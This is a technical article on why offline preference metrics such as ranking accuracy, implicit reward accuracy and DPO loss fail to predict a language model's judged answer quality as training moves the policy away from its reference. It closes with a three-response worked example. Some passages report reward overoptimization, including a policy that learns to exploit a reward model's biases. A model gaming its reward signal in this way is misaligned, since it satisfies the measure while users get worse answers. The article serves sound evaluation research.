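# Why offline preference metrics stop predicting a language model's behaviour as its policy drifts

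## What do offline preference metrics measure, and what do they leave out?

Given a prompt x, a language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y and samples its answer from this distribution. Researchers call the distribution a policy, a term from reinforcement learning, in which systems learn from reward. To make a policy's answers more helpful or less harmful, developers have a person or another model choose the better of two answers to the same prompt, then train the policy on many such choices.

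Researchers can also use the stored comparisons to test the trained model without generating new text or paying for new judgements. An offline preference metric computes the probability of each stored answer under the model and scores how well those probabilities agree with the recorded choices. But users see what the model writes, not the stored answers. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, found that one such metric and the judged quality of the model's own answers can move in opposite directions late in training.

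### From comparisons to a training objective

A preference pair consists of a prompt x, a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻. Chen and colleagues note that most public datasets rely on a single rater or publish only the majority verdict. A pair that split the raters 51 to 49 therefore looks the same as a unanimous one.

To turn choices into numbers, researchers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. It supposes that each response has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the gap between their rewards:

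$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 2 means 88%. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example of how strong this assumption is. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, Bradley-Terry requires A to beat C about 77.8% of the time, but real raters' preferences may not fit that pattern.

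A reward model is a neural network that learns r from stored pairs, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. In the older training recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy then learns to write responses that earn a high reward, subject to a penalty for moving away from a reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

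The reference model is normally the policy's starting point, a model already trained to imitate good answers through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). To estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence KL(π‖π_ref), one samples responses from π and averages the natural logarithm of the ratio of each response's probability under π to its probability under π_ref. The unit is the nat. Two identical models have a divergence of zero; at 5 nats, responses sampled from π are about 150 times as probable under π as under the reference model, on a geometric average. The order of the arguments matters, since KL(π_ref‖π) averages over the reference model's responses and generally gives a different number. The coefficient β sets how strongly training penalizes KL(π‖π_ref). Without that penalty, the policy could come to produce responses unlike any that the reward model was trained on, where the reward model's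 scores mean little.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without both the separate reward model and the sampling. Their argument starts from the known solution of the penalised problem above. The best policy takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

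Here Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over all possible responses. Solving for the reward gives β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] plus β log Z(x). The awkward term is the same for every response to a given prompt, though, and Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs nothing except likelihoods of stored responses:

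$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y^+,y^-)}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

The method is called DPO, and the quantity β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] is the *implicit reward* of a response. It is positive when training has made the response more probable than it was under the reference model, and negative when less probable.

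### Four scores for one stored pair

The offline metrics are all simple functions of four log-likelihoods, those of the preferred and rejected responses under the current model and under the reference model. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-likelihood of −120 and the rejected one −100, and after some training the current model gives them −115 and −108. With β = 0.1, the implicit rewards are 0.1 × 5 = 0.5 for the preferred response and 0.1 × (−8) = −0.8 for the rejected one.

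| Metric | What it records for a pair | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | 1 if the model gives y⁺ at least the likelihood of y⁻, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Implicit reward accuracy | 1 if y⁺ has the higher implicit reward, otherwise 0 | 1 |
| Reward margin | Implicit reward of y⁺ minus implicit reward of y⁻ | 1.3 |
| Preference loss (DPO) | −log σ(reward margin) | 0.24 |

A dataset's score is the average over its pairs. The two accuracies disagree on this pair because implicit reward accuracy measures how training changed the responses' probabilities relative to the reference model, while ranking accuracy compares the probabilities after training. Training made y⁺ more likely and the rejected response less likely, so the implicit reward orders them correctly, and the margin corresponds to a 79% chance that y⁺ wins. But the trained model is still about 1,100 (e⁷) times as likely to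 write the rejected response as the preferred one, down from nearly half a billion (e²⁰) times under the reference model, so ranking accuracy counts the pair as wrong.

Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model's log-likelihood for y⁻ exceeds that for y⁺ by c, the current model ranks the pair correctly if and only if its loss on that pair is at most −log σ(βc). With c = 20 and β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.127, about half the loss in the table. The opposite disagreement also occurs. If the reference model ranked a pair correctly by a wide margin, training can shrink that margin without reversing the ranking, and the implicit reward then favours y⁻. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, so every implicit reward is zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.693, regardless of the ranking accuracy.

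Response length complicates these metrics because a response's log-likelihood is a sum over its tokens, the word fragments that a model writes one at a time, and no term in the sum is positive. Longer responses therefore tend to have lower log-likelihoods regardless of quality, yet raters often prefer them. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of open models, documents that bias in its unfiltered preference data. One correction is to divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens. If y⁺ in the invented pair has 60 tokens and y⁻ has 40, the averages are −1.92 and −2.70, and the pair now counts as correctly ranked although the model has not changed.

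Length normalisation can move a model's ranking accuracy from below chance (50%) to slightly above it. On the validation pairs of the AlpacaFarm dataset, Chen and colleagues measured an accuracy of 42% for Zephyr-7B-DPO, an open chat model, without normalisation and 54% with it. For Llama 2 7B Chat, the figures were 40% and 53%.

A high implicit reward accuracy does not settle the question either. Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, trained a model with DPO on the public UltraFeedback dataset. In almost half of the training pairs that its implicit reward ordered correctly, the preferred response had the lower average log-likelihood. They consider this a defect of DPO because, they argue, the average approximates the quantity that guides generation. Their argument is fair for search procedures that rank candidate responses by average log-likelihood, but less convincing for ordinary sampling,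 which draws one token after another and so produces each response with exactly its unnormalised probability. Chen and colleagues remark that it is unclear how one would sample from a length-normalised likelihood.

Training objectives also differ in whether they normalize by response length, so reward margins from different papers can be on different scales and hard to compare. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes experiments with both forms: standard DPO, which sums log-probabilities over tokens, and a variant from the OLMo models that divides each log-ratio by response length and sets β to 5.

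### The average that users experience

None of these scores involves anything the model has written. To measure that, one draws a response from the model for each prompt and has it judged. With g(x, y) for the judge's verdict on a response, *on-policy judged quality* is the expectation

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[g(x,y)\big]$$

"On-policy" means that the responses come from the policy under evaluation. The commonest version is the *win rate*, for which an opponent π₀ answers the same prompts and the judge picks a winner:

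$$\mathrm{WinRate}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\;\mathbb{E}_{y_0\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\big[P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big]$$

A win rate depends on the prompts, the opponent and the judge. The benchmark AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts and uses GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, as both opponent and judge. Arena-Hard has 500 prompts and uses an older version of GPT-4 as the opponent. Meng and colleagues' best model has three win rates that measure slightly different things: 65.9% on AlpacaEval 2, 72.4% on the same benchmark after a statistical correction for response length, and 59.1% on Arena-Hard.

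An offline metric is calculated from the model's probabilities for fixed responses that somebody else chose, whereas a win rate averages a judge's verdicts over the model's own responses, weighted by how often the model produces each one. In the invented pair, the two stored responses have probabilities of roughly 10⁻⁵⁰ and 10⁻⁴⁷. Such small values are normal because any particular long text is improbable, including those the model does write. But almost all of the probability is therefore on responses that appear in no stored pair, and the quality of those responses has no effect on the four scores in the table.

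*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model can rank responses accurately without being able to generate a correct one. Each prompt in the experiment describes a graph, a network of points and connecting lines, and the task is to find a Hamiltonian cycle, a closed route that visits every point exactly once. Each stored pair contrasts a correct cycle with an incorrect ordering of the points. After training on these pairs, a small model, Pythia-1B, reached an implicit reward accuracy of 0.993 on unseen graphs, but it generated no correct cycles for either the training or the test graphs.

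Razin and colleagues support this result with a proof that a policy's implicit reward can place every correct response above every incorrect one, by a margin δ, while the policy's chance of writing a correct response is at most exp(δ/β) times the reference model's. When δ equals β, that factor is about 2.7, so if the reference model succeeds once in a billion tries, the policy will still almost always fail. They chose this task because checking a cycle is far easier than finding one. The result therefore shows that a model can rank answers perfectly and almost never write a correct one, but it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary chat, where a fine-tuned model already writes acceptable answers most of the time.

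Zhang and Ranganath argue that a win rate is the only sound evaluation that preference data alone can support. First, they require that when the prompt, the model's response and the opponent's response are fixed, the score must rise with the probability that the judge prefers the model's response. Second, when any of these varies, the score must weight each case by its frequency. Only win rates, or averages of an increasing function of the preference probability, satisfy both conditions. The proof is correct given these conditions, but it depends mostly on the frequency condition, which an evaluator may have reasons to reject. For example, someone concerned about a catastrophic response that occurs once in a million prompts will not want it to count for only a millionth of the score. That person still needs to know which responses the model produces and how often, including the rare ones,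 and ranking accuracy and implicit reward accuracy on stored pairs do not measure this.

*Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) calls evaluation on fixed candidate responses discriminative and evaluation on the model's own responses generative. The two can be weakly related. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found little or no correlation between DPO models' implicit reward accuracy and their win rates in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*.

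### Whose responses are in the data?

Statisticians studied a version of this problem long before chatbots. A website might log which advertisement it showed each visitor and whether the visitor clicked. Its operators want to know how a new rule for choosing advertisements would have performed, but the log doesn't record how visitors would have responded to advertisements they weren't shown. Dudík, Langford and Li (2011), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning*, describe the central difficulty, which is that the log doesn't contain actions in the proportions in which the new rule would take them. *Off-policy evaluation* means estimating the value of one policy from data that another produced. The *behaviour policy*, μ, generated the data, and the *target policy*, π, is the one being evaluated. Some methods correct the proportions by reweighting the logged data.

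The same setup applies to language models, with the prompt in place of the visitor, the response in place of the advertisement, and the judgement in place of the click. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses a modest number of human-labelled responses from an earlier model and a larger number of unlabelled responses from a newer one to estimate V(π) for the newer model. The paper notes that human labels tend to lag behind the models that need evaluating. The language case is harder because a model chooses among more responses than anyone could list, whereas a website chooses among a few dozen advertisements. A new model may therefore seldom or never repeat a response from the log.

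Preference training is more complicated than the advertising example because it involves three distributions. The data source μ generated the stored responses. The reference model π_ref is the baseline for the KL penalty and the implicit reward. The current model π is the one being evaluated. In the textbook version of DPO, all three are the same at the start, because the developer samples both responses from the reference model, has people compare them, and starts training from that same model.

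When developers reuse public data, the model that produced the responses is no longer the same as the reference model. In the original DPO paper, Rafailov and colleagues reduce this mismatch by training a substitute reference model on the preferred responses when the model behind a dataset is unavailable. Many later projects have a larger mismatch. In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) used DPO for an open model that they built from scratch. Their stored responses came from two outside models, Qwen3-32B and the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B, while training started from Instella's own fine-tuned checkpoint. Before the first update, the current model and the reference model were therefore identical, but neither had produced the stored responses.

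Some projects deliberately narrow the mismatch. For part of their experiments, Meng and colleagues discarded the stored responses, sampled five new ones per prompt from the starting model, scored them with a separate ranking model, and kept the best and worst as a pair. This brings μ close to π_ref, but the two still differ because the selection drops the three middle-ranked responses.

These distinctions matter when someone says a model has "drifted". Training penalises KL(π‖π_ref), but an evaluator with old labels needs to know the distance between π and μ, which can be large even when KL(π‖π_ref) is zero, as at the start of Instella's training. Measurements also differ in what they average over. Meng and colleagues report a KL divergence from the reference model computed on preferred responses from a held-out set. Because this averages the log-ratio over stored text rather than the model's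 own samples, it can be negative, which a true KL divergence cannot be.

### Three gaps

Three separate things can go wrong when an evaluator uses an offline preference metric to estimate V(π), and fixing one does not help with the others.

The metric may measure the wrong quantity. Ranking accuracy measures how often a model assigns a higher likelihood to the preferred response in a pair. Even with ten million pairs and flawless labels, it would be a very precise estimate of how often the model orders such pairs correctly, not of how good its answers are. Zhang and Ranganath show that fresh data doesn't solve this problem, because even when a DPO loss is computed entirely on new samples from the current model and its opponent, a lower loss need not mean a higher win rate.

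Even an evaluator who measures the right quantity can average it over the wrong distribution. For example, a judge might correctly score every careful answer 0.8 and every confident fabrication 0.2. If the old model fabricated 5% of the time and the new model fabricates 50% of the time, the old model's stored answers average 0.77, while the new model's would average 0.5. The stored labels are all still accurate, but their average overestimates the new model's score by 0.27 because it was taken over the old model's answers.

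Another source of error is the *imperfect judge*. Xiang and colleagues write g* for the verdict of a trusted human rater and ĝ for the verdict of a model standing in for one; the difference between them is the judge's error on a given response. Human raters also have biases, and Chen and colleagues cite several studies in which judge models missed that a response violated its instructions. Response length is another commonly suspected source of bias. Meng and colleagues compared several models, including one trained with CPO, a method that tends to produce long answers. It won 28.8% of its comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, but 23.8% after the correction for length, with the same prompts, opponent and judge. Sampling from the current model does not remove the judge's error. A win rate on fresh responses has the right form and the right distribution, but when a judge model supplies the verdicts,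 the win rate includes that judge's average error on those responses.

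## What happens to these metrics as training moves a model away from its starting point?

In 2024, four research groups compared offline scores with judged quality over the course of preference training. Chen and colleagues plotted ranking accuracy against win rate. Rafailov and colleagues, in their paper on overoptimization, plotted implicit reward accuracy against win rate for three losses. Tang, Guo and colleagues, in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, compared models that learn from stored responses with models that learn from their own. Shi, Land and colleagues, in *Understanding Likelihood Over-Optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, asked whether answers improve when the preferred responses become more likely. These are the founding experiments on the question, but their models are now old and small. The largest has 35 billion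 parameters, and most have 7 billion or fewer.

| Study | Models trained | Preference data | Judge of the models' own answers | Measure of drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | HH-RLHF (chat) | GPT-4, 500 responses | Distance between weights |
| Rafailov and colleagues | Pythia 1B, 2.8B, 6.9B | TL;DR (summaries of Reddit posts) | GPT-4 Turbo, 256 prompts | KL(π‖π_ref) |
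| Tang and colleagues | T5X 770M, 3B, 11B | Four sets: summaries, helpfulness, harmlessness, chat | An 11B preference model, 2,048 prompts | KL(π‖π_ref) |
| Shi and colleagues | Command R 7B, 35B | UltraFeedback and a proprietary set | A closed reward model, 433 prompts | None directly; likelihoods and training steps |

### Ranking accuracy starts low and barely rises

Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which a model gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one, for a range of open models on six public datasets. It was mostly below 60%, although one would expect preference training to make it high. On test pairs from HH-RLHF, a dataset in which crowdworkers compared answers from Anthropic's early assistants, every model scored between 45% and 47%, or between 49% and 53% with length normalisation. The exception was a synthetic dataset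 on which several models exceeded 90% with normalisation, including some with no preference training.

Two of these models have published versions from before and after DPO. On the HH-RLHF test pairs, ranking accuracy went from 46.7% to 46.1% for Tulu 2 7B and from 46.2% to 46.5% for Zephyr 7B. Those models may never have trained on HH-RLHF, so the group also ran DPO on that dataset, using GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the time the validation loss reached its minimum. The loss fell mainly because the margin widened on pairs the model already ranked correctly.

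Perhaps the objective never asked for more than this. The KL penalty holds the model near its reference, so even perfect training would leave some pairs in the wrong order. To find out how many, Chen and colleagues derive the likelihood ratio that a perfectly trained model would have:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y^+\mid x)}{\pi^*(y^-\mid x)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

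Here α is the share of raters who prefer y⁺. The *idealised ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs for which this ratio is greater than 1. In the invented pair from the previous section, the reference model favours y⁻ by 20 nats and β is 0.1. If three quarters of raters prefer y⁺, the second factor adds only log(3)/0.1, or about 11 nats, so the perfectly trained model still ranks the pair wrongly. The order reverses only if more than 88% of raters prefer y⁺.

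The formula requires individual votes, which few datasets publish. Chen and colleagues used the AlpacaFarm validation pairs, which have four raters each, and computed the idealised accuracy for five values of β between 0.01 and 10. Four preference-tuned models had accuracies 19 to 59 percentage points below the median idealised accuracy. The gap was smallest for Gemma 7B IT with length normalisation (54% against 73%) and largest for Llama 2 7B Chat without it (40% against 99%).

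There are two reasons to be cautious about the larger figures. Where all four raters agreed, the calculation sets α to 0.999, although four matching votes are weak evidence of near-universal agreement. The unnormalised figures also seem inconsistent with the formula. At β = 10, an α of 0.999 adds only 0.7 nats to the log-likelihood difference between two responses, which is often tens of nats. The idealised accuracy should then be close to the reference model's own, yet the lowest of the five values for Llama 2 is 91%. At β = 0.1, a common setting in DPO, the same α adds 69 nats, which would correct many more errors. A large gap is therefore credible for ordinary DPO, though its exact size is doubtful.

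Chen and colleagues do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and a model with a low score may still write good answers. An evaluator needs to know whether changes in the score correspond to changes in the answers.

### Accuracy and win rate part ways

To test this, Chen and colleagues saved checkpoints while training Pythia 2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF. At each checkpoint, they computed the model's ranking accuracy and had it answer 500 prompts from the training data. GPT-4 then chose between each answer and one from the reference model.

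Accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, but later the win rate fell while accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was still falling then, so the usual sign of overfitting, a rising loss on held-out data, was absent. A developer who kept the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss would have trained past the best win rate. With 500 responses, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so a dip between two neighbouring checkpoints is weak evidence of a decline, and the trend across checkpoints is better evidence.

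Their second experiment changes how strongly the loss depends on the reference model. It replaces the reward margin inside the DPO loss with

$$\beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi(y^-\mid x)} + \gamma\,\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}\right)$$

Setting γ to 1 gives ordinary DPO, and setting it to 0 removes the reference model from the loss. The group trained models at nine values of γ from 0 to 2, for five epochs (passes through the data), and kept the best model for each value. When γ was 1.25 or more, accuracy and win rate rose and fell together. Among the models whose weights had moved furthest from their starting values, higher accuracy was associated with a lower win rate.

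These results fit the idea that drift breaks the link between the two measures. But γ controls drift and also changes which pairs the loss makes easy to correct, so the experiment varies the objective and the distance from the starting model together.

Another limitation is that Chen and colleagues measured distance by how far the model's weights had moved, which has no fixed relation to how much its answers change. A small change in the weights can alter the output far more than a large change in a different direction. Later papers sometimes overlook this distinction. For example, *AMaPO* (2025) cites the experiment for the claim that ranking accuracy predicts performance within a certain range of KL divergence, but the experiment gives no such range. The win-rate comparison is also limited to one model and one dataset.

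### Quality peaks partway through

Rafailov and colleagues measured KL(π‖π_ref). They trained three sizes of Pythia on 92,000 pairs of summaries from TL;DR, at seven values of β. A smaller β allows a larger divergence, which they call a wider KL budget. GPT-4 Turbo compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with the human-written ones in the dataset.

They repeated the experiment with two relatives of DPO. All three losses depend only on the reward margin m, but they treat large margins differently:

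- DPO uses −log σ(m), which always falls as the margin grows.
- IPO uses (m − 1)², which penalises a margin above its target as well as one below it.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − m), which is indifferent to any further increase once the margin reaches 1.

Under all three, win rate rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. With the wider KL budgets, models did best after about a quarter of an epoch, or roughly 23,000 pairs, and then got worse. This decline began before the models had seen any pair twice, so it can't be due to memorising repeated pairs.

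With d for the square root of KL(π‖π_ref), the group fitted the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

which Gao, Schulman and Hilton had proposed in 2023 for RLHF with a separate reward model. It peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1). The curve halved the typical error of a quadratic in the KL divergence itself, but a quadratic in d did about as well. The data therefore support a hump without singling out this formula.

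The divergence at which quality starts to fall also varies. The 1B model drifted furthest for a given β and began to degrade almost at once. The 6.9B model held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. In a smaller check on Gemma 2 2B and an Anthropic dataset, quality again rose and then fell with DPO and SLiC.

Tang and colleagues found this on all four of their datasets. They first trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model and used it to relabel every stored pair. They later used the same model to compare the trained policies' answers with those of a fixed opponent. Some policies were trained *offline*, on the stored pairs. Others were trained *online*, where the policy sampled two responses to each prompt and a smaller preference model, trained on the relabelled pairs, picked the better one. Both kinds used the IPO loss.

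Win rates rose and then fell in both online and offline training, so learning from fresh samples does not prevent the decline. But online policies generally had higher win rates at the same KL divergence, and their best results beat the best offline results on every dataset. The group tried several learning rates, penalties and training lengths for the offline runs but only one configuration for the online runs, so the comparison probably favours offline training, if anything.

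### Better at classifying, worse at writing

A rise and fall in quality would be harmless if an offline metric peaked at the same point. Rafailov and colleagues plotted each checkpoint's implicit reward accuracy against its win rate. They found little or no correlation for DPO and SLiC, and a weak positive one for IPO that disappeared within each model size. Larger models were better at both classifying pairs and writing summaries, so the two abilities looked connected when the sizes were pooled. Training loss predicted win rate no better than accuracy did. An evaluator who validated either metric on models of mixed sizes could easily conclude that it works, and then find it useless for choosing between checkpoints of one model.

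In Tang and colleagues' experiments, offline policies reached an implicit reward accuracy of 60% to 70% on the stored pairs, while online policies stayed slightly below 50%, yet the online policies wrote better answers. Among the offline policies alone, accuracy had little correlation with win rate.

In the experiments on Pythia, people labelled the stored pairs and a version of GPT-4 judged the new answers, so some of the divergence could reflect a difference in taste between the raters and the judge. That can't explain this result, because the golden model both labelled the pairs and judged the answers. The golden model's preferences may still differ from those of real people.

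Developers still report offline accuracy as a sign that training worked. *AgenticGen* (2026), which describes a system for generating video advertisements, reports that DPO raised average preference accuracy from 50.18% to 57.41%. However, the first figure is a ranking accuracy and the second is an implicit reward accuracy, so some of the apparent gain may come from the change of metric. Even a real gain of seven points on stored pairs would be weak evidence that the system generates better advertisements, because Tang and colleagues' offline policies improved by more than that and still lost to policies that scored below chance.

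### How likely should the preferred response be?

All the metrics so far compare a preferred response with a rejected one, so a model can satisfy them even as both responses become less likely, if the likelihood of the rejected one falls faster. Several developers have tried to prevent this by adding a loss term that rewards a high likelihood for the preferred response. Shi and colleagues tested whether a high likelihood helps.

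They trained two sizes of Cohere's Command R model with DPO, IPO and a hinge loss similar to SLiC, at six settings each. They used two datasets, UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and a proprietary set of over 100,000. On held-out pairs, they measured the average log-likelihood per token, without subtracting the reference model's. To judge the models' own answers, they scored each answer and a competitor's with a closed reward model and converted the difference in reward into a win probability. The main competitor was GPT-3.5 Turbo.

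Win probability was highest at intermediate likelihoods. A quadratic curve fitted the relationship with about 24% less error than a straight line for the 7B model and 26% less for the 35B model. Some improvement was guaranteed, because a quadratic can never fit the same points worse than a line, but this reduction is substantial. The gap between preferred and rejected responses predicted win probability no better. Under DPO and IPO, the settings with very large gaps lost win probability after about 1,000 steps. The best models gave middling likelihoods to both preferred and rejected responses. Adding the extra term to the loss did not solve the problem. It had little effect on the answers when it barely changed the likelihoods, and it could also raise them too far.

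This agrees with the other experiments. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the preferred responses became less likely under every kind of training, and offline training reduced their likelihood most. Rafailov and colleagues saw win rates rise and then fall as the preferred responses became less likely. Their reference model had been trained on those same responses, so the average log-ratio log[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] approximates −KL(π_ref‖π). Win rates therefore rise and then fall whether one measures the divergence as KL(π‖π_ref) or KL(π_ref‖π).

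Agents that use software tools may be different. *Self-Evolution for Multi-Turn Tool-Calling Agents via Divergence-Point Preference Learning* (2026) compares 16 DPO configurations on tau2-bench, a benchmark with tasks in areas such as airlines, retail and banking. One overfitted configuration's banking score fell to 0.01. A model could have a large reward margin and still lose behaviour that had been correct before training. Checking whether the preferred response had a positive implicit reward was more informative than the margin for choosing checkpoints.

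The two findings may be compatible. A Reddit post has many good summaries, so a model can move probability away from the stored one and still write well. A tool call may have only one correct form, so any probability it loses goes to errors. Consistent with this, Shi and colleagues found that models that gave preferred responses a higher likelihood scored better on NaturalQuestionsOpen and TriviaQA, two sets of trivia-style questions. The best checkpoint for recalling facts may therefore not be the best one for open-ended chat.

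Shi and colleagues also looked for warning signs that don't require a judge, by tracking the ten most likely next tokens at each step. Under DPO and IPO, the entropy of these ten tokens, which measures how evenly the probability is spread among them, rose at first and then fell. The turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. Under the hinge loss, the entropy kept rising, but the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, so the model sampled unlikely tokens more often. Someone watching only for a fall in entropy would have missed this change.

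### Does it help to bring the data closer?

If the problem is the distance between the model and the data, data closer to the model should help. Tang and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations for the advantage of online learning, then tested whether closer data improves training.

One possible explanation was coverage, meaning that an online policy might see a wider variety of responses. The group saved every pair that an online run had produced and trained a new policy on the same pairs in random order. On most datasets this did little better than ordinary offline training, although on chat data it performed almost as well as online training. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, and shuffling them slightly did no harm. The benefit of online training therefore depends on the policy seeing each pair while it still resembles the version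 that wrote the responses.

Tang and colleagues tested the other explanation, that the stored responses were not very good, by replacing them with pairs sampled from a fully trained online policy with a high win rate. Offline training on these better responses improved the starting model only slightly.

They then varied where the two responses in each pair came from. Pairs that combined a response from the starting model with one from an online policy at step 800 worked better than pairs that combined the online policy's responses from steps 800 and 4,000. The original dataset was also hard to beat. Both datasets are close to the starting model, the original because the group had fine-tuned that model on all the responses in it. Mediocre responses like those these policies already produced were more useful for them than excellent responses they rarely produced.

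Two further experiments limit how far this generalises. When the group replaced IPO with a loss that trains the model to imitate the winner of each pair, shuffled online data worked about as well as online training, so the importance of order depends on the loss. The gap between online and offline training also narrowed, but slowly, as policy size increased to 11 billion parameters.

Training on fresh samples can also make a policy worse. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, reports that online DPO did worse than offline DPO when the reward model was separate from the policy. The policy learned to exploit the reward model's biases, whereas offline training used that model only once, to label a fixed dataset. Tang and colleagues' online policies also declined eventually. Bringing the data closer to the policy removes one source of error but makes the result depend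 more on the model that judges the samples.

### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have directly replicated the curves of accuracy against win rate on a model from 2025 or 2026. In the closest study, *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) examined how to choose training settings. They trained five sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, with many combinations of learning rate and β, and tested whether validation loss identifies the combination that gives the best answers, as measured by four chat benchmarks.

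Validation loss mostly did not predict chat results. Choosing the combination with the lowest validation loss scored 0.62 on average, on a scale where 0 is the best available combination and 1 the worst, and for the smallest model it picked the worst one. The correlation between lower loss and better chat results was −0.19 for the 0.6B model, 0.50 for 1.7B, 0.37 for 4B, 0.16 for 8B and 0.47 for 14B. Pooled across the five sizes, the correlation between lower loss and the combined chat score was only 0.18.

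β changes the scale of the DPO loss, so comparing losses across values of β is somewhat unfair. Mahadik and colleagues therefore also ranked the learning rates within each β, but agreement with overall benchmark performance still ranged from −0.67 to 0.67, depending on model size. The choice of judge doesn't explain this weak agreement either, because two judge models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, ranked the combinations almost identically for every model size above 0.6B, with correlations of at least 0.90.

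These correlations are weak but mostly positive, so the metrics are poor predictors but not consistently misleading ones. The study also compares finished models rather than tracking one model as it drifts, so it confirms half of the 2024 result, that a better score on stored pairs doesn't ensure better answers. Theory gives no reason to expect otherwise, since DPO does not guarantee that a lower loss means a higher expected reward, as *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes. No one has yet tested whether the relationship turns negative in current models at large drift.

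### What the experiments leave entangled

In all four studies from 2024, judged quality could peak and then fall during preference training, and scores on stored pairs did not reliably mark the peak. The studies do not establish that drift caused the fall. In each of them, the models that had drifted furthest had also been trained for longer, with a weaker penalty, or with a different objective. Any of these might damage a model's writing directly and also make the model drift.

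The four studies also leave open whether distance from π_ref or from μ matters, since none of them measures KL(π‖μ), the divergence from the policy that wrote the stored responses. Tang and colleagues' main experiment started from a model trained on those responses, so π_ref and μ were close and their effects are hard to separate. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia on responses from Anthropic's models, so μ and π_ref differed somewhat from the outset. Accuracy and win rate still rose together at first, so a mismatch with the data source may not be enough to break the link between them. Tang and colleagues came closest to varying μ with the starting model fixed when they changed datasets, but they tested how well policies learn from each dataset, not how well a metric computed on it predicts quality.

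A cleaner test would score a series of finished checkpoints on the original pairs, pairs from the reference model and pairs from the checkpoint itself, with one judge labelling all of them. If accuracy on the checkpoint's own pairs tracked win rate but accuracy on the original pairs did not, the problem would be the data's distribution. Tang and colleagues ran part of this test by measuring how well each policy classified pairs of its own samples, with the golden model as the judge. No policy did significantly better than chance, including online policies with high win rates. This suggests that fresh pairs alone would not make implicit reward accuracy a measure of quality. The evidence is tentative, because two samples from one policy are often about equally good, which makes them hard for any classifier to rank.

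## How can a model score better on fixed pairs while its own answers get worse?

The effect appears even in a small invented example. Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a perfect judge scores their quality at 1, 0.5 and 0. The dataset contains one pair, in which y₁ is correctly preferred to y₂, and does not include y₃. The table compares the reference model with two policies that training might produce, with β = 0.1.

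| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | Reward margin | DPO loss | Value V(π) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.45 |
| Policy A | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.640 | 0.70 |
| Policy B | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.640 | 0.035 |

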